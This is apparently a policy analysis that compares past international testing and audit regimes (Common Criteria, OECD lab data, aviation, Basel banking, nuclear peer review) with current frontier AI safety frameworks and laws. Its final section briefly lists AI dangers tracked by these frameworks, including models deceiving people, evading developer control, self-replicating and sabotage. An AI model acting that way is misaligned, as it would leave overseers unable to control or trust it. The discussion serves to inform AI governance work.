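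The limit still took effect. The German certifier's summary, BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, states that the arrangement of September 2014 covers evaluations against a collaborative profile, and otherwise only those up to EAL2. Members thus continued to trust each other's results where a shared document specified what to test or the evaluation was fairly shallow, but they no longer promised to accept results that depended heavily on another country's expert judgement. Elicitation in AI evaluations also depends on that kind of judgement.

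Recognition also spread tests of doubtful value. In the late 1990s security researchers began to publish weaknesses in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. A laboratory could check every claim in a security target and still learn little about whether an attacker would get in. Lipner credits the Orange Book with encouraging manufacturers to include basic access controls, though they might have done so without it.

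China translated ISO/IEC 15408 into a national standard in 2001, but it has stayed outside the recognition arrangement and runs its own certification scheme. In 2010 it made certification compulsory for 13 kinds of security product sold to its government. Foreign suppliers had objected to the scheme, partly because they feared having to show their source code to Chinese laboratories. China and the arrangement's members therefore use much of the same vocabulary for evaluations but don't accept each other's results. China could adopt another country's AI standard in the same way without either government gaining any assurance about the other's models.

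### Laboratory rules after a fraud

The second standard began with a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a company near Chicago that tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for manufacturers. In the mid-1970s, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered that the laboratory's staff had invented results and replaced dead animals without recording the replacements. A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

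The FDA published draft rules for laboratories, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), in 1976 and final ones in 1978. The rules cover how a laboratory works but do not specify which tests it should run. A study needs a written plan and a named director. A quality-assurance unit independent of the study checks the work, and the laboratory has to keep the raw data so that someone can examine it years later.

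Other countries joined before most of them had built competing systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich industrial countries, set up an expert group to write international principles. According to the foreword to those principles, the United States led the group, which based its work on the FDA's 1976 text. Experts from sixteen other countries took part. The OECD adopted the principles in May 1981, when its members produced about four-fifths of the world's chemicals.

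Along with the principles, the OECD adopted a decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data. According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, one part of the decision is binding. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and GLP, regulators in the other member countries must accept its data. The other part only recommends that countries use the guidelines and GLP in their own testing. The binding duty therefore falls on regulators, and a laboratory that ignores the guidelines only loses the right to have its results accepted abroad.

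OECD members initially made this promise without a common system for checking laboratories. In 1989 the OECD required each member to set up a system of laboratory inspections and audits of individual studies. The Government of Canada notes that the same decision limited the duty to accept data to countries that had established a monitoring authority. Since 1997 countries outside the OECD have been able to join if they accept both the 1981 and 1989 decisions.

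An inspector looks at the laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures, then traces some finished studies back to their records. If a report states that four of 50 rats developed tumours, the inspector should be able to find a record for each rat and the tissue samples behind the four diagnoses. These checks directly address what happened at Industrial Bio-Test, but they don't help if an honest laboratory chooses an insensitive test.

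A company could get a clean result in a toxicity test just by giving the animals very little of the chemical, so test guidelines have to prevent this. Under the OECD guideline for 90-day rat studies, for instance, the laboratory should choose a top dose high enough to cause some toxic effect without killing the animals or making them suffer severely. A laboratory that finds no effect can normally stop at a fixed limit of 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. The equivalent in an AI test would be a rule that evaluators keep adding attempts, tools and computing time until the score stops rising or they reach an agreed budget.

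### Shared data and separate decisions

Suppose a German laboratory finds that rats can take 50 mg of a solvent per kilogram of body weight each day without harm. Regulators in two other countries accept this figure, so the company selling the solvent pays for only one study. The first regulator divides the figure by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, and sets a daily limit of 0.5 mg per kilogram. The second divides it by 500 because it is more cautious about children, which gives a limit of 0.1 mg. If people are likely to take in 0.3 mg, the solvent is legal in the first country and illegal in the second.

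The OECD has been more flexible about which data a country must ask for. In December 1982 it adopted a minimum set of data for new chemicals, but it lets countries make exemptions based on a chemical's nature or the quantity a company makes. Countries could therefore agree on what counts as a valid test without fully agreeing on which chemicals need one.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the OECD's environment, health and safety programme saves governments and industry a net €309 million or more a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down into €317.87 million of savings and €8.835 million of costs, or about €36 saved for every euro spent. It also reports that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. The programme includes other kinds of shared work, so the total is a poor measure of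 what mutual acceptance alone saves, though avoiding repeated animal studies must account for a large share. The OECD was also assessing its own programme, partly from surveys of the governments and industries that take part.

The chemical agreement probably came sooner than the computer one because other governments joined the drafting while the American rules were still new. They also had an organisation whose decisions could bind its members, and they didn't have to agree on when a chemical was safe. The seven computer-security bodies had to reconcile criteria that laboratories and companies were already using, and then trust one another's final verdicts.

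Both histories support starting with a national standard. They also support giving other governments seats early, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend for AI. But both standards became international, so they can't show how often national standards fail to do so. They also dealt mostly with duplicated costs. Neither required a government to admit foreign inspectors to a secret weapons programme or to keep its leading company's product off the market.

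### A hacking test under each arrangement

Suppose a developer wants to sell a new model in the United States and Japan. A Canadian laboratory tests the model on 50 practice networks, with ten attempts at each. The model breaks into three networks with its mitigations on and 22 with them off.

Under an arrangement like the Common Criteria, governments, developers and laboratories would first write a protection profile. It might allow a model to break into at most five networks with its mitigations on. The laboratory would report a pass, the Canadian certifier would review the work, and both importing countries would accept the certificate. Japan might have preferred a limit of two, but it would have had to argue for that during the drafting. If the profile didn't specify the number of attempts, a developer would have a reason to choose a laboratory that allowed only one.

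Under an arrangement like the OECD's, the governments would agree on the networks, the ten attempts and the records to keep, but not on a limit. Canadian inspectors would check that the laboratory's transcripts supported both scores. The United States and Japan would have to accept the scores as valid data. The United States could then allow the sale, while Japan could decide that 22 networks with the mitigations off was too many. Of the six points to be agreed, the arrangement would mostly settle the method and leave the threshold and the penalty to each country.

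That makes the OECD's approach easier to agree on, but it offers less protection for AI than for most chemicals. Japan can mostly keep out a solvent it has banned, but a model on sale in the United States could help someone there attack a Japanese hospital. The harm from some chemicals also crosses borders, and shared data wasn't enough to prevent it. To protect the ozone layer, governments negotiated common limits on production and use in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

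The exception for classified information would also matter more for AI than it did for computers, where it applied to a limited set of government uses. The most important AI tests may themselves be secret. A government could then decline foreign results, or refuse to share its own, in the cases that worried it most.

AI evaluators also need tests that the models haven't seen, whereas the OECD can publish its guidelines because publication doesn't change how a rat responds. Governments could publish the method and have each laboratory build new computer networks to a common description, but they would have to check that the networks were equally hard to break into. They could run the same reference model on each set, much as an example product might have helped the Orange Book's evaluators. With 50 networks in each set, however, a model that normally breaks into half of them would show a gap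 of at least 20 percentage points about one time in twenty by chance, even if the sets were equally hard. Detecting smaller differences would take larger sets or repeated trials.

### Slow tests and changing models

The obvious objection to both precedents is that they took years and tested things that hardly changed. A chemical is still the same substance after a 90-day study, but a frontier developer could develop dozens of models in the fifteen years between the Orange Book and the first recognition arrangement.

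Computers also changed too quickly for the Orange Book. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers. By the time evaluations became common, customers were connecting their machines to networks. This strengthens the objection because it shows that a technology can change faster than its standard even when products last for years.

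The OECD offers the best model because it keeps the duty to accept valid data separate from the test methods. That duty dates from 1981, but the OECD continually reviews and updates its test guidelines, so governments can add a better test without renegotiating the whole agreement. The Common Criteria now work somewhat similarly. In late 2025, for example, specialists were collecting public comments on changes to the tests for disk encryption. AI institutes could likewise agree once on how to inspect laboratories and accept data, then revise the tests every few months.

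Institutes could also start accepting each other's results before their methods were identical, as NIST did in 1996 with products evaluated under three different sets of criteria. That would suit a test with a large margin for error. For example, if a model failed at every practice network in one institute's thorough test, a second institute might reasonably accept the result, even if it would have built the networks differently.

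A laboratory can identify the model it tested by calculating a short digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters a single number. A regulator can then check that the developer is releasing the same model. However, the same weights can be much more capable with new tools or more computing time, so the laboratory also has to report the tools and computing time it used.

Quarterly revision would still be much faster than anything the OECD or the Common Criteria members have managed by consensus. Governments would probably have to let their evaluators change the tests without getting every government's approval each time, which would mean promising to accept results from tests that didn't yet exist. That promise would be easier to make for data than for certificates, because a government that has to accept a score can still refuse the model.

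## Audits and peer review in aviation, banking and nuclear power

The Common Criteria and the OECD's chemical agreement let governments share tests of particular products. In aviation, banking and nuclear power, outsiders often judge an organisation instead, such as a country's aviation authority or the staff of a reactor. Americans helped to start the main schemes in all three industries, but other countries' reasons for joining varied by industry. Foreign airlines and banks risked losing business in the United States, while nuclear operators feared accidents at one another's plants.

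### Rating other countries' aviation authorities

In January 1990 an Avianca airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. That December the newspaper Newsday published a series on the poor safety records of some foreign airlines. In August 1992 the FAA announced that it would assess how other countries supervised their airlines.

The FAA usually assesses a country's aviation authority after an airline from that country applies to fly to the United States. The FAA says the Department of Transportation must first ask it whether the authority can certify and supervise airlines properly. Assessors normally visit the authority and work through a checklist. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*, the list has eight parts, beginning with the country's aviation law, its operating regulations and the structure of the authority. A country that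 required inspections by law but employed two inspectors for 60 aircraft would probably fail, even if none of its airlines had ever crashed.

The FAA took these requirements from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, whose members accept a duty under the Chicago Convention of 1944 to supervise their own airlines. The United States added a penalty for failing to meet the requirements.

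The FAA has published its ratings since September 1994. A country is in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. According to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*, Israeli airlines in Category 2 could keep their existing American routes but couldn't start new ones. After the upgrade, they could add flights and carry the flight codes of American airlines, which bring in passengers. The rating doesn't restrict domestic flights or flights to other countries. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean countries in Category 2. Mexico, whose earlier downgrade OPSGROUP discussed, was back in Category 1.

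Two-thirds of the authorities the FAA first assessed had deficiencies, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2022). By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA cites as broad evidence that the programme works. But the FAA removes a country from the list after two years without relevant flights or other regular contact. Suppose it assessed 90 countries and 60 failed. If 40 of those gave up American routes and dropped off the list, only 15 of the other 20 would need to improve for the pass rate to reach 90%. The threat of losing routes has probably improved supervision, but by less than the two percentages suggest.

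The same notice introduced an earlier penalty, so a country starts to lose business before the FAA reaches a finding. Once the FAA tells a country that the agency's concerns call for a reassessment, it freezes the country's air services to the United States at their current level and stops accepting approvals that the country's authority issues under bilateral agreements.

### ICAO's own audit

In 1992 ICAO's members also passed a resolution noting that some countries might struggle to supervise their airlines. According to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, voluntary audits began in 1996. Two years later the members voted to make them mandatory and to pay for them, and the new programme started in January 1999. The first audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. From 2005 ICAO extended them to all its safety standards, including those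 on air traffic control and accident investigation. It carried out about 40 audits a year in the cycle that ended in 2010, and every member had to host at least one (ICAO).

The heads of national aviation authorities did not agree to put audit results on ICAO's public website until 2006. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that the site by then held results for 162 countries from the audits of 1999 to 2004. ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" if auditors find that a country isn't supervising its airlines well enough to ensure that they follow ICAO's standards. Such a declaration doesn't necessarily mean that any particular airline is unsafe.

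An audit by ICAO, a UN agency, carries no penalty, and ICAO can't close American airports to anyone. But the FAA considers poor ICAO audits when it decides which countries to reassess, and it may use information from others instead of visiting a country itself. In its history, ICAO doesn't credit the FAA with prompting the audits, but the timing suggests that American pressure helped. Many governments probably also preferred to be audited by an organization in which they had a vote.

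Countries agreed on aviation standards decades before the FAA began checking whether foreign regulators met them. That order matters for AI because an American body that judged foreign AI regulators today would have no agreed standards to hold them to.

### A bank rule for others to follow

A bank's capital is mainly money shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Oatley traces the American push for a common capital rule to the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s. The nine largest US commercial banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil 140% of their capital, and the three countries couldn't keep up the payments. Congress approved $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund's response but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign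 competitors, particularly Japanese ones, would gain an advantage. Congress then tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after Bankhaus Herstatt failed in West Germany. Bank supervisors from those countries met there and compared national capital rules, without agreeing on a minimum. American regulators lost patience and turned to the Bank of England, which also worried about thinly capitalised Japanese banks in London. After three months of talks, the two sides announced a common proposal on 8 January 1987. According to the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), they hoped it would be a basis that Japan and the other G10 countries "can follow".

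Seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and they feared that refusing the common standard would shut them out of New York and London. Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that governments agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to rule out the status quo. In the earlier coordination game, a country with its own rules got 1 point by keeping them and 0.5 by switching to the other country's standard, so it kept them. If exclusion cut the value of keeping them to zero, the country would switch and end up worse off than before anyone proposed a common standard.

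Japan's finance ministry already wanted the country's banks to hold more capital, and it used the foreign pressure against them at home. Japan also got the terms changed. Its banks owned shares that had risen greatly in value, and they wanted to count 70% of these unrealised gains as capital. In September 1987 the American, British and Japanese regulators settled on 45%. The Basel Committee published a draft that December and the final accord in July 1988, eighteen months after the bilateral proposal.

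The concession soon caused problems. A bank with ¥100 billion in unrealised gains on shares could count ¥45 billion as capital, but it lost all of that if falling share prices wiped out the gains. Japanese share prices roughly halved after 1989, and many banks' capital shrank just as their loans were going bad.

### The 8% ratio and how banks gamed it

The accord required internationally active banks to meet this minimum by the end of 1992:

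capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The weight was 0% for loans to the governments of OECD countries, 20% for loans to OECD banks, 50% for mortgages and 100% for ordinary loans to companies. A bank that lent $100 million to each group would have risk-weighted assets of 0 + 20 + 50 + 100 = $170 million, and would need 8% of that, or $13.6 million, in capital. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee, said that the negotiators had chosen 8% "by the seat of the pants". That ratio was roughly what the better-capitalised banks already held.

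The standard still spread quickly. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s, although the accord had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for wider adoption.

Banks soon found ways to meet the ratio without becoming safer. A loan to a company with the best credit rating required as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, which paid more interest. Banks could also package their good loans as securities and move them off their books. Suppose a bank has $100 million in company loans, half with a 1% chance of default and half with a 5% chance. It needs $8 million in capital. If it sells the safer half, it needs only $4 million. The ratio is still 8%, but the average risk of default on the bank's remaining loans has risen from 3% to 5%. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way amounted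 to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

Regulators responded by letting banks measure more of the risk themselves. A 1996 amendment allowed banks to use their own models for losses on traded assets, and the revised accord of 2004 let them use their own estimates of risk for loans too. Two banks with $100 billion in identical loans and $4 billion in capital could then report very different ratios. A bank whose model gave the loans an average weight of 30% would report 13.3%, while one that used 60% would report 6.7% and fail to meet the minimum. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, many people lost faith in banks' reported ratios during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and the Committee's own studies found a worrying spread in how banks measured risk. In 2017 the Committee limited how far a bank's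 models could lower its capital requirement.

An AI standards body could have both problems if developers trained their models to a fixed test or ran the tests themselves with little elicitation. Hassabis's secret, frequently changing tests are a sensible answer to the first problem, but countries would find it hard to agree on new tests that often. The Basel Committee proposed its revised accord in June 1999 and took five years to finish it. Oatley blames disputes over who would gain from the changes, and prefers national rules under broad international principles, with a review of each country. The Committee added a similar review in 2012. By 2016 it had examined every member's capital rules, and many members had brought theirs closer to the standard.

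Members can still abandon a Basel standard. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie asks whether the United States will pull back from the next one, though she expects the slow, technical process to withstand political pressure.

### Nuclear operators reviewing one another

After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules wasn't enough and said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. INPO has no legal authority over them, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors, makes the binding rules and fines companies that break them.

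INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to evaluate each plant, and in 1991 it did so about every 17 months. The teams look beyond compliance to problems that may not break any federal rule, such as operators habitually silencing an alarm before reading it. Between visits, INPO follows data on equipment, power output and incidents. If it finds a large enough gap, it records an "area for improvement", as its vice president Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

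The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports and plant ratings confidential, and relies on chief executives to press one another to improve. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, considered the executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% by the late 2000s. INPO probably contributed to the increase, but so did federal regulation and nearly three decades of experience.

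Insurance makes INPO membership less voluntary than it looks. By 1991 INPO was sending its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which utilities had set up to insure their property and cover the cost of replacement power. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the NRC, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that wasn't a member.

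INPO told the GAO that publication would make utilities defensive, so they would try to meet the minimum rather than admit weaknesses and improve. This is plausible, but secrecy also left the public less informed. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for instance, it dropped a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such warnings regardless.

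The NRC's inspectors may read INPO's reports at the plant, but they may not take them away or base regulatory action on them. They can accept these limits because they inspect the plants themselves and utilities must report serious problems to them anyway. The danger is that a regulator will do less because the industry is doing more. In the early 1980s the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, has justified a plan for fewer inspections partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

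### From INPO to a world association

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 showed operators elsewhere that an accident at a reactor in a closed country could ruin their reputation. In May 1989, at a meeting in Moscow, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which includes nearly all companies that run commercial nuclear plants. Teams of staff from different countries review plants for WANO, which, like INPO, keeps the results confidential. The two organizations also collect and share operating data from around the world.

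WANO adopted INPO's method but has fewer ways to make operators act on the results. It has no single regulator or common insurer to back it, so it depends on persuasion and pressure from other members. Tokyo Electric Power belonged to WANO when three of its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. One accident doesn't prove the reviews are useless, but membership didn't ensure that the company had protected the plant against a large tsunami.

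The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) brought Soviet and Western operators together during the Cold War, which few government inspectorates could have done. Companies could let foreign colleagues into their plants partly because the visitors couldn't punish them.

### Exclusion, secrecy and accidents

| | Aviation | Banking | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | FAA and ICAO | National supervisors, with reviews of each other's rules | INPO and WANO |
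| Whom they check | National aviation authorities | Banks | Plants and their operators |
| Who can exclude | The US government, from new routes | Governments with large financial centres | National regulators, and insurers in the United States |
| What is public | Ratings and audit results | The common minimum and banks' reported ratios | Very little |
| Events that prompted it | Avianca crash | Herstatt failure and debt crisis | Three Mile Island and Chernobyl |

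Governments changed foreign behaviour most where they controlled something foreigners needed, even if their control was limited. The FAA lets a country's existing flights continue, and the fear of losing access to two cities was enough to get Japanese banks to negotiate.

Publication helped outsiders in aviation because the FAA or ICAO had done the checking. It helped less in banking because banks increasingly calculated their own figures. Secrecy worked for INPO because everyone who had to act on a report could read it. But a foreign government deciding whether to admit an AI model would have to trust the American body completely if it could see neither the report nor the model. It might accept an arrangement like the NRC's, with its experts reading the results on site and taking no copies, but only if they could also run some tests of their own.

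Accidents or financial crises preceded all of these schemes, but international agreement hasn't always required one. The computer-security bodies merged their criteria largely to spare manufacturers a second evaluation. Companies and governments seem to need a bigger shock before they let outsiders judge their operations. Many accidents also lead to no such scheme, which is easy to overlook when studying only the schemes that exist.

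The shock needn't kill many people. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, yet every nuclear utility lost public trust and political support. An AI accident might not affect every laboratory in this way, because customers could easily switch from one laboratory's model to another's. The laboratory's rivals might then profit from the accident unless governments restricted all laboratories.

### How close these come to an industry-funded AI body

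INPO is the closest precedent for the body Hassabis proposed. The industry pays for it, specialists do the work, and it looks for problems that the law doesn't cover. But utilities oversee INPO, according to its own account published by the NRC, whereas Hassabis wants independent members to hold the majority. American utilities in 1979 were also mostly local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. AI laboratories compete directly, and sharing their mistakes would give rivals useful information.

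INPO gets candid answers partly because it can't shut down a plant. It told the GAO that even publishing its evaluations would push it into a regulator's role. The body Hassabis proposes would start with voluntary reviews and later decide which models could go on sale in the United States. Developers who expected this would have a reason to be guarded from the start. It would help to separate the two jobs, as the nuclear industry does. One organisation could review laboratories in confidence while a government agency ran its own tests and decided on releases. FINRA can do both because it can compel its members to answer.

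The banking agreement is a better guide to moving from a national standard to an international one, because an industry body can't close a national market or negotiate with a foreign finance ministry. The United States and Britain could have their testing institutes draft a common method and then offer it to other countries, as they did with bank capital, but they would need to let those countries change it. They should also expect trouble if they made a concession that left the tests less reliable, like the one they made to Japan on unrealised gains.

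INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. New AI developers could give a voluntary standards body a similar reason for not joining, and they would not risk losing a licence or insurance policy by staying out.

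## What current rules and company frameworks treat as critical

Frontier AI has no agreed standards like the ones behind the FAA's ratings. But by late 2026 several governments and companies had written down which abilities they consider most dangerous, and nearly all included hacking and biological or chemical weapons. They agree much less about other dangers. Even when two of them list the same danger, they may set different thresholds for it.

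### Nine texts and six points

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the US executive order of June 2026 as relying on voluntary clearance before release.

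The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is official guidance with no legal force of its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote a separate framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have their own policy. In the table, "weapons" means chemical and biological weapons, and in some texts nuclear and radiological ones too.

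| Scheme | Dangers | Threshold | Method | Timing and access | Who sees results | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Developer sets risk tiers | Developer's tests, usually with outside evaluators | Before sale, then updates | EU AI Office; public summaries | Developer must reduce the risk; EU can fine it or withdraw the model |
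| California | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, evasion of control | Developer sets and publishes | Developer decides | Report due by release | Public; state emergency office | Fines for breaking the act |
| New York (from 2027) | Close to California's | Developer sets and publishes | Developer decides | Report due by release | Public; a state office | Fines, higher for repeat violations |
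| US order | National security risks | Classified process | Classified process | Voluntary, before release | Cleared officials | No penalty for refusing |
| China's framework | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful content | Grades of risk | Left to other standards | Whole life of a system | Left to other rules | Guidance only |
| Shanghai framework | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication, automated research | Yellow and red lines | Laboratory's own tests | Development and release | Public in part | Suspend work beyond a red line |
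| OpenAI | Weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Own tests and expert judgement | Before release; at Critical, also during development | Public in part | Safeguards before work continues |
| Anthropic | Weapons, automated research, sabotage | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons | Own tests and expert judgement | Before release | Public in part | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Tracked and critical capability levels | Early-warning tests and wider review | Before launch, sometimes before internal use | Public in part | Safety case review |

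The three laws and codes that bind developers, or soon will, mostly let them set their own thresholds. California requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and follow its own framework, but sets no minimum, so a careless company could comply by publishing a lenient threshold.

Companies have nonetheless begun to write one framework for several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) released in May, is its official framework under both California's act and the EU code. Its four categories of danger match the code's, and its examples of severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident) come from California's definition. One document can therefore satisfy two governments, although another company's might do so with different thresholds.

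OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "harmonized". Khan finds that a wider group, which includes the EU code, CAISI and companies' voluntary commitments, doesn't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Both may be right, because the state laws resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Even so, California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours.

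Khan thinks disclosure would be the quickest part to standardise, because California's act and the EU code already provide templates. Agreeing on what must go into the reports could take longer. She points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

### Weapons and hacking

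The public texts and the three companies' policies agree most closely on biological and chemical weapons. All of them cover help with making these weapons. Most also mention nuclear weapons, but OpenAI observes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it concentrates on biological and chemical threats. An international evaluator without clearance would have the same difficulty.

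These rules and policies overlap less on hacking than the table suggests. The EU code covers models that make attacks easier for people to carry out. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang had a model write all the software for an attack on a power grid, but the gang made each decision, the EU code would clearly cover that danger, while California's wording might not. Anthropic's own policy has had no formal threshold for hacking, although the federal law the company proposed would require tests for it.

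The texts also differ on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main internal policy, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's act sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would count as catastrophic under California's act but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold to focus attention on the worst risks, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

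### "High", "Critical", CB-1 and critical capability levels

OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for each danger. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

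Google DeepMind uses "critical" for a level closer to OpenAI's High. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds mitigations. The harm doesn't have to be of a new kind. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels to notice less extreme risks sooner. In California's act, a "critical safety incident" is an event, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model.

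Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. CB-1 is therefore roughly comparable to OpenAI's High threshold, and CB-2 to its Critical threshold, but a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

The baseline is one reason. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of making a particular pathogen with those tools, has a 4% chance with today's tools, and would have a 5% chance with the new model. Compared with 2021, the new model would raise the chance fivefold. An evaluator who used today's tools as the baseline would report a 25% increase, and might call it minor. A fixed baseline also keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each of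 ten models made success 25% more likely than the one before, the chance would rise more than ninefold in total.

Evaluators may also differ in how much evidence they need before they say that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed one, without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had. It regards the result of a single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. These are sensible precautions, but OpenAI's final decision is "a holistic judgment" and its thresholds don't specify a score. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold for hacking vague. The threshold requires a model to automate attacks, and the post points out that a model might give human hackers enormous help before it could do that.

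Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. At Critical, its policy is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that developers have reduced the risk to a manageable level, before it launches a model at a critical capability level. For advanced abilities in AI research, it also does so before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further in one respect, as it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according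 to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI has left itself room to depart from its own thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under such a clause, the least careful developer can influence what others release, and the temptation resembles that in the prisoner's dilemma. A common threshold would help only if it also bound that rival.

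### Manipulation, loss of control and automated research

OpenAI used to track the risk of models manipulating people on a large scale. In 2025 it moved this risk out of its main policy and into its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying (Fortune reported the change). Google added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation the same year. OpenAI's framework for regulators now covers manipulation, as the EU code does, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release would catch an influence campaign better than testing before release. In Shanghai, evaluators who tested models in 2025 placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion. An OpenAI model could therefore get a warning in Shanghai for an ability for which OpenAI sets no threshold.

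More of the texts mention loss of control, but they mean different things by it. California's act refers to a model that evades the control of its developer or user. OpenAI describes three tiers based on both how well a model works on its own and how well it can deceive people, and says most of this may change substantially. Khan notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, have no accepted measurements. Without such measurements, an agreement that named both would seem stronger than it was.

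The companies' thresholds for automated research also differ. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it produces a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of 20, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic has used a lower threshold, two years of AI progress compressed into one. A threefold speedup would therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold, although OpenAI would also count a superhuman AI researcher as Critical, whatever the speed. California's act doesn't list automated research as a danger.

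OpenAI has since suggested a common scale. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's pause in training that September as a reason for common standards.

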